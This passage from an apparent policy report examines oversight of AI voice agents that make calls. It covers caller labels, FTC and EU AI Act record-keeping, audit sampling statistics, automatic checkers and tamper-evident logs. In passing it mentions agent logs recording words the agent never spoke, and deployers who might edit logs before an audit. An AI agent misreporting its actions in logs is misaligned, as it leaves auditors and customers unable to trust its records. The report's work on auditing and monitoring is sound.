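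Other figures that Altwlkany and colleagues collected also make the contrast look smaller. People in the United States receive about 7.5 robocalls a month on average, while the call-screening company Hiya estimates that Brazilians receive 28 spam calls. The definitions differ, since spam can include calls from human salespeople, but Brazil does not seem to have solved the problem.

In nine out of ten of the recorded calls, the displayed number came from the same country as the number called. Some callers surely falsified local numbers, which people are more likely to answer, but domestic telemarketers using their own numbers would produce the same pattern. The researchers read the pattern as strong evidence of falsification, although the records don't show which calls used falsified numbers.

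Since 19 November 2025, Italian operators have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day that come from abroad but display Italian numbers. This is simpler than signing every call, because the operator at the border needs to know only where a call entered the country and what number it displays. It must still let through Italians who phone home while travelling. The daily total does not measure how many fraudulent calls still get through from Italian lines or with foreign numbers.

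Chile requires commercial callers to use the prefix 600 if the customer has a relationship with them and 809 if the call is unsolicited. Customers can understand these prefixes without knowing anything about signatures, and a sales call from an honest insurer's AI agent would be easy to recognise. A fraudster would presumably use neither. Canada has required STIR/SHAKEN since November 2021, which might make it the best comparison with the United States, but the study doesn't give the number of Canadian lines in the honeypot.

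The study was not designed to test any of these measures. A better test would count calls to the same numbers for several months before and after a rule took effect, with a similar country as a control. On present evidence, Italy's filter is the most promising measure for the United States to copy, and the FCC has already asked about a similar one. It would mainly burden businesses with foreign call centres, which can currently display their US numbers lawfully.

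### A signed statement that an AI is speaking

None of these systems would show the patient that the clinic's caller is a machine. In principle, the token could include that information. Her telephone might then display "AI agent calling for Elm Street Clinic" before she answered and keep it on the screen throughout the call, which a spoken announcement cannot do.

*Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT) Extension for Rich Call Data*, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in July 2025, extends the token to other information about the caller and the call, such as a name, a logo and the reason for the call. A clinic could already write "appointment reminder from our AI assistant" as the reason. However, telephones would treat this as ordinary text and couldn't reliably sort or screen calls by it.

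The IETF's draft *VESPER* (July 2026) would help show who holds a number and whom they have authorised. The holder would get a certificate for the number and link it to a web domain, and could list the providers allowed to place calls from the number. If the clinic listed only Twilio, a call that showed the clinic's number but came through another provider would look suspicious. Twilio would still have to stop its other customers from using the number, because the list authorises a provider rather than a particular call.

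*Problem Statement for an AI-Session-ID in SIP* (Serafini, 2026) proposes an identifier that would help companies match up the parts of an AI call as it moves between systems. Its name comes closest to suggesting a label for AI calls, but the identifier would not tell the person called that an AI was speaking. No standards draft for that purpose appears to exist.

The first difficulty with a signed statement that a caller is an AI agent is deciding who should sign it. The originating provider carries the sound but doesn't know how the customer produced it. Analysing the audio to find out would raise the wiretapping questions discussed earlier and might mislabel people who speak through text-to-speech devices. The platform knows that its agent is speaking, and the deployer knows on whose behalf. A workable statement would therefore come from the platform, with the deployer's authorisation,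 and the provider would add it to the signed token. The FCC could make this easier by adding AI use to the questions that high-volume callers answer when they sign up.

Truthful signing suits some callers much better than others. The clinic wants patients to recognise its calls, and in one survey that the FCC cites, 78% of people had missed an important call in the previous month because they did not answer an unidentified caller. The clinic would probably gain more answered calls from a verified name than it would lose from an AI label. The insurer has the same reasons to avoid a label as to avoid a spoken disclosure, and customers would see the label before they even picked up.

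A platform that labelled every call might lose the insurer to a competitor that didn't. Voluntary labels would therefore appear mostly on calls that people already welcome, and an unlabelled call could still come from a machine. Regulators would have to reward labels or penalize their absence. The FCC has asked whether more reliable A ratings should protect a call from being blocked or marked as spam, and it could give similar protection to calls with a truthful AI label and a verified name. It could also make labels compulsory for high-volume callers and fine platforms that left them out. The platforms' records would show which calls their agents made.

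A label for human callers would be much harder to trust. The provider signs the token while setting up the call, before anyone speaks, and a human greeter can hand over to an agent fifteen seconds later. If the TransNexus figures are typical, more than half of calls would also lose any label on the way, and many restaurants' landline telephones could not display one. The order call would get no label, because the token describes the caller and the machine answers this call.

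The wording on the screen would need as much care as the signature. A fraudster who rents a number under his own name and truthfully declares that he uses an AI agent would qualify for the label. If the phone then displayed "verified AI agent" beside a green tick, some people would trust him more than if it displayed nothing.

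## What records of individual calls could achieve

A patient could learn from a label on her screen that a machine is calling, but not whether it will stop calling when she asks. To find that out, somebody has to examine calls the agent has already made. In a call-level audit, an auditor uses stored entries about individual calls, known as call-level records, to decide whether each call broke a rule.

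Testing a model before release cannot replace records of individual calls. The tester chooses the conversations, and the deployer later adds its own instructions, calling list and connections to other software. An insurer's agent that accepted every refusal in testing can still call back a customer who refused if nobody updated the calling list. Yearly compliance reports cannot replace call records either, because they describe policies and training, and a company can write a good one without listening to any calls.

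In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditing from auditability, which means that a system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. They point out that an audit may find that a rule was obeyed, that it was broken, or that the evidence can't settle which. If an insurer's call records omit the basis of consent, auditors could not tell whether the calls were lawful, however many records they read.

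### What a useful record holds

The table shows a completed record for one sales call. The last column shows which entries the US FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) already requires. The rule governs most interstate sales calls to consumers.

| Field | Entry for one sales call | Required by the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The insurer's legal name, the platform, the number displayed and the number called | Yes |
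| Time | 3 December 2026, 23:04:11 UTC, lasting 2 minutes 6 seconds | Yes |
| System | Agent release 4.2, with the versions of its model and voice | No |
| Instructions | Car insurance script 17 | Yes |
| Basis of consent | Web form signed on 14 November, with a copy of the page the customer saw | Yes, if the seller relies on consent |
| Disclosure | "I'm an AI assistant", played in full by the fourth second | No |
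| Request to stop | "Take me off your list" at 1 minute 48 seconds; number blocked two seconds later | The date, but not the words or the delay |
| Hand-over | None | Yes, if a transfer took place |
| Outcome | No sale; the agent ended the call | Yes, in outline |

The software should write each entry when the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports this advice from compliance guides, which warn against waiting until the end of a task to reconstruct the record. For a voice agent, the disclosure entry should also come from the audio the system played, since a log can contain words the agent never spoke, as in the freight negotiations.

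Records should also include failed attempts, because a list of completed calls would not show that a dialler had rung the same mobile eight times before the customer picked up. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools for tracking agents rarely represent retries and hand-overs as separate stages.

### What the FTC already requires

In 2024 the FTC rewrote the record-keeping part of its rule for the first time since 1995. By the time its investigators traced a call to the right telephone company, the company had sometimes deleted its records. The records they did obtain showed that a call had taken place but not what it was about. Since 15 October 2024, sellers and telemarketers have had to keep a record of each call themselves. They must keep most records for five years, up from two.

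An insurer and the company that calls for it must both keep these records unless they divide the work by written agreement. Failing to keep a required record is a violation, so neither can protect itself by keeping no records. The rule excuses accidental gaps in the call entries if the company has proper procedures, trains its staff, monitors compliance and corrects the error within 30 days of discovering it.

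The FTC requires a seller that relies on consent to keep a copy of the request as the customer saw it, along with the customer's answer. A list of IP addresses and times is not enough. If the seller asked aloud, it must keep a recording of both the question and the answer. An auditor could then hear how much of the question the agent had spoken before an apparent "ok".

FTC staff have written that the whole rule applies to AI-enabled calls, but it was written for human salespeople and recorded messages. A seller must keep a copy of every unique prerecorded message, but may have to keep only the script for an AI agent that composes its own replies. A telemarketing trade group objected that good salespeople depart from their scripts, and the FTC answered that each call still has an associated script. That answer works less well for an AI voice agent, because its instructions may not contain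 any sentence that the customer hears.

The rule also requires companies to keep records of their sales employees and to make each invented name traceable to one employee. An AI agent called Anna could run on one model on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the required records would not show the change. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Adding the system's version to the records the FTC requires would be a modest step toward such identifiers.

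Another gap is that a company need not keep the numbers, time, duration or outcome of a call, including any transfer, if a salesperson enters a single number by hand. If a human greeter dials this way and then passes the customer to an AI agent, the company may therefore not have to record the hand-over. The FTC created this exemption for businesses without calling software, such as shops whose staff phone customers. It won't help a company that calls people in large numbers, since that takes automatic dialling.

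Most of the other sample calls fall outside the rule. The reminder and booking calls do not sell anything, and sales calls to businesses are exempt from the record-keeping duties. Crowell & Moring's *New FTC Telemarketing Sales Rule Amendments* explains that the rule has generally exempted calls that customers make. In a separate amendment in January 2025, the FTC extended the rule to calls from people responding to advertisements for technical support. The rule now covers a customer who phones an advertised number about a computer virus, but not one who orders a pizza. For the sales call, state insurance regulation can put the insurer itself beyond the FTC's reach, but a separate company that calls on the insurer's behalf still has to follow the rule.

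The FTC's rule makes audits possible but doesn't require anyone to conduct them. An insurer can keep five years of perfect records that no outsider reads unless an investigator asks for them.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, including some voice agents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring, sorting emergency calls, recognising emotions and influencing how people vote. A campaign's agent that phones voters to win their votes would probably qualify, and a sales agent that changes its pitch when a customer sounds angry might too. An agent that only handles appointment reminders or pizza orders would not qualify.

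Insurance is harder to classify. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an agent that sells car insurance falls outside it. An agent that asks life insurance customers whether they smoke may only collect answers for another system that sets the price. But Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission would treat the two as a single system, which would bring the agent under the logging duty.

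These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that companies can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. It does not mention consent, disclosure or requests to stop. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers.

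Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. The FTC extended its retention requirement from two years to five because two years did not always give it time to finish an investigation. A European deployer could lawfully delete its logs after six months, before a customer realised anything had gone wrong. However, a duty to keep everything for years would conflict with data protection law.

Audits can also affect the employees who take over calls from an agent. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that an employer uses only to meet a legal duty, such as logging transactions, does not count as monitoring staff. If the law required a clinic to check its calls and the clinic used an automatic checker only for that, the checker would probably be outside the high-risk category. It could become high-risk if the clinic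 also used the results to rate its receptionists.

### Random samples and automatic checkers

An auditor can check for breaches by listening to a random sample of calls rather than every call. If 1% of an insurer's calls break a rule, the chance that 300 randomly chosen calls are all lawful is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 300 therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one breach. If only 0.1% of calls break the rule, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. At two minutes a call, the smaller sample takes 10 hours to hear and the larger takes 100 hours.

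Measuring how common breaches are takes many more calls than finding one. An auditor would need about 9,500 calls to estimate a 1% breach rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. A small audit can also miss many breaches. An insurer that made 2 million calls could have broken the rule in nearly 20,000 of them even if an audit of 300 found no breaches.

Breaches are unlikely to be spread evenly. A faulty update might affect one day's calls, or an agent might miss only the requests to stop that people make in Spanish. Auditors should therefore sample each language and each release of the agent separately, which they can do only if the records show which release handled each call.

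Software can check every call, but its mistakes add up. Suppose a platform handles 2 million calls, of which 0.5%, or 10,000, break a rule. An automatic checker catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other calls:

- Breaches flagged: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- Lawful calls flagged: 1,990,000 × 0.02 = 39,800
- Share of flagged calls that are breaches: 9,500 ÷ 49,300 = about 19%

Four out of five flagged calls would be lawful, so a regulator could not fairly fine anyone based on a flag alone. Listening to all 49,300 flagged calls would take more than 1,600 hours, most of a working year for one person. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would help far more than catching the few breaches still missed, because about 70% of flagged calls would then be real breaches.

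Even the worse checker would be useful for finding faults to fix. A random sample of 300 calls it flagged would contain about 58 breaches, compared with one or two in 300 drawn from all calls. But an auditor couldn't tell from flagged calls how many breaches the checker misses. The 500 undetected breaches would be among the 1.95 million calls that passed, and the auditor would have to listen to roughly 11,700 of those calls, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

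A checker may also repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent mishears a price, the wrong price will look normal in its transcript, so at least some checks have to start from the audio.

### The case for compulsory audits

Some duties apply during a call, such as disclosing that the caller is a machine or accepting a request to stop. Complaints reveal only some breaches of these duties. People do report unwanted calls, and the FTC received nearly 4 million Do Not Call complaints a year between 2019 and 2023, but they can't report a missing disclosure if they took the agent for a human.

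Good records would reveal many breaches that nobody reports, and AI voice agents make such records easier to produce. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design AI agents, unlike human agents, to record their activities automatically and in detail. If an independent auditor examines enough of the records and a regulator can penalise the breaches the auditor finds, deployers have a strong reason to fix their agents.

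Keeping records may not lead to independent scrutiny, because the deployer or its platform normally holds the records that could be used against it. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since no published trial seems to have measured whether auditing AI calls reduces the number of breaches.

### Deployers can edit their own logs

An insurer that learns of an audit might add a missing disclosure to its records or delete the calls that went badly. Hash chaining makes such changes visible. The software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each log entry and stores it in the next one. If somebody changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 501.

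Nian and colleagues rank records by the protection they have:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: anybody with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained: changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed: outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system |

Even with a chain, a deployer that controls the whole log could change entry 500 and recompute every fingerprint after it. To prevent this, the system can regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as a regulator or an auditor. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a version that stores fingerprints on a blockchain, outside the operator's control. The agent should not be able to rewrite the log either. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a US government cybersecurity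 centre has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

Such protection need not slow the conversation. Nian and colleagues describe a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and writes a signed, chained record of each one. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little for anyone to notice, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls in a test. An insurer could use a similar program to block a call if there is no consent on file. The program would not catch an agent that misquotes a price, because speaking is not a tool call.

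A more basic limit of tamper-evident logs is that they preserve false entries as well as true ones. They also cannot reveal calls that the deployer never logged. To find those, the auditor needs a list from another source, such as the originating provider. The auditor could draw 300 calls at random from the provider's list, ask the insurer for the matching records, and treat each missing record as a failure. The insurer could not know in advance which records the auditor would check. The auditor would have to draw the sample soon after the calls, because the FTC found that some telephone companies keep easily retrievable records for only a few months.

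Reconstructing deleted records is a poor substitute for keeping them. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the words AI agents generate, so an auditor can later identify which agent produced each passage. When the researchers removed all identifying labels, the method attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% of passages correctly. The method also cannot show whether an agent broke a rule.

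A common format would make outside sampling cheaper, because an auditor would not have to learn each platform's system. The IETF is working on one called vCon, a standard container for call recordings, transcripts and chat logs. *The vCon* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026), an overview of the format, was still a draft on 30 September. In another draft, McCarthy-Howe (2026) proposes storing the agent's session alongside the conversation. According to the minutes of a 2026 IETF meeting, the session record would include the agent's tool calls and their results. An auditor could then see whether the agent updated the calling list after it said "I've removed you."

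### Fraudsters will not keep logs

Fraudulent callers will keep no records, or false ones, so audits of deployers would do almost nothing to stop them. Customer-identity records kept by the originating provider are more useful against fraud. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* reports that the FCC has asked whether independent auditors should check providers' compliance with know-your-customer rules.

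Audits are better suited to harms that identifiable companies cause. They could reduce missing or late disclosures, ignored requests to stop, false claims about a product, calls at night and transfers that leave the customer on a dead line. Audits could also reveal errors that matter to customers but break no telephone rule, such as how often a pizzeria's agent gets an address wrong.

An audit can't address some other harms, even when the company is honest. If a website sold the insurer a forged consent form, the record will contain a convincing copy of the forgery, and only the customer can say that she never signed it. An auditor could phone a sample of customers to ask, but each would then get another unexpected call. A record also can't show whether the customer understood what the agent told her, and an audit wouldn't stop calls that are lawful but unwelcome.

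Auditors can test some companies without using company records. They could enter monitored telephone numbers on insurance comparison websites, answer the calls that follow, ask each agent whether it is a machine and then tell it to stop calling. Later calls to the same numbers would show which sellers ignored the request. Unlike the owners of Infobip's honeypot numbers, these auditors would first give consent and then withdraw it. To test an agent that receives calls, such as the pizzeria's, an auditor only has to phone and order something.

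### Recordings invade privacy

A complete archive of calls would be valuable to thieves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a full log may contain personal data, the agent's intermediate reasoning and details of its access rights. When the FTC proposed its new rules, the radio company Sirius XM and a small-business federation argued that the rules contradicted the agency's own advice to collect as little data as possible.

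The FTC replied that its call entries mainly describe what the business did. It said the only new consumer details were telephone numbers and, optionally, email addresses instead of postal ones. It also banned selling lists created for these records or using them for other purposes. These are good reasons to accept short entries about times and numbers, but they would not justify keeping five years of recordings in which patients discuss their symptoms.

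A sensible compromise is to keep the facts of every call and the audio of only a few. If a platform kept the audio of a random 1% of its 2 million calls for 60 days, auditors would have up to 20,000 recordings. The platform should select the calls after they end, so nobody can treat the selected ones differently. Where the law requires everyone's consent to recording, the platform would still have to notify every caller, because any call might be selected.

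Facts recorded without audio are weaker evidence, because the software being checked wrote them. An entry may show the disclosure as played in full when a fault in the audio connection had silenced it. An auditor can compare the entries with the audio for the sampled calls to estimate how often this happens and how far to trust the entries for the other 99% of calls.

People may also withdraw permission to keep a recording. The IETF's *vCon Lifecycle* (2025) points out that everyone who received a copy would then have to delete it. Its successor, the IETF's *vCon Lifecycle Management using SCITT* (2026), proposes recording events such as consent in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. If the ledger contains only a fingerprint of the recording, the company can erase the audio without altering the ledger. But the company has to keep the number of a customer who asked it to stop calling, because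 otherwise it may buy the same number on a new list and phone her again.

### Small firms bear the cost

The FTC estimated that storing call records would cost each company an average of $5 more a year, although telemarketers told the agency that storing records of hundreds of millions of calls would be enormously expensive. A database of 56 million calls that the agency had received took up 2.9 gigabytes, or about 52 bytes per call. Audio is also cheap to store. At ordinary telephone quality, 2 million two-minute calls take up about 1,900 gigabytes, which would cost roughly $380 a year at the cloud price the FTC used.

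Labour costs much more. The FTC estimated that each company would spend 50 hours adapting its systems, which comes to about $1,550 at the hourly wage of $30.97 that the agency used. At that wage, listening to 300 two-minute calls costs about $310, not including time to write up the results. Doing this every month would cost about $3,700 a year, which is little for an insurer but a lot for a single pizzeria. Small firms may also struggle to prove that they kept the records they should. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* lists proof of log retention among the likely gaps.

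Platforms should therefore do most of the record-keeping. The pizzeria would supply what only it knows, such as whether an order arrived at the right address. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests a similar division for AI agents in general, in which developers build the logging and deployers adapt it to their own use.

However, a sample of calls from a whole platform can miss a problem at one business. Suppose a platform answers calls for 1,000 equally busy restaurants, and one owner deletes the disclosure from the agent's instructions. That restaurant receives 0.1% of the calls, so an auditor would have to sample about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance of hearing one of the restaurant's. The platform can find the deletion much more easily by comparing every restaurant's instructions with the approved wording each night.
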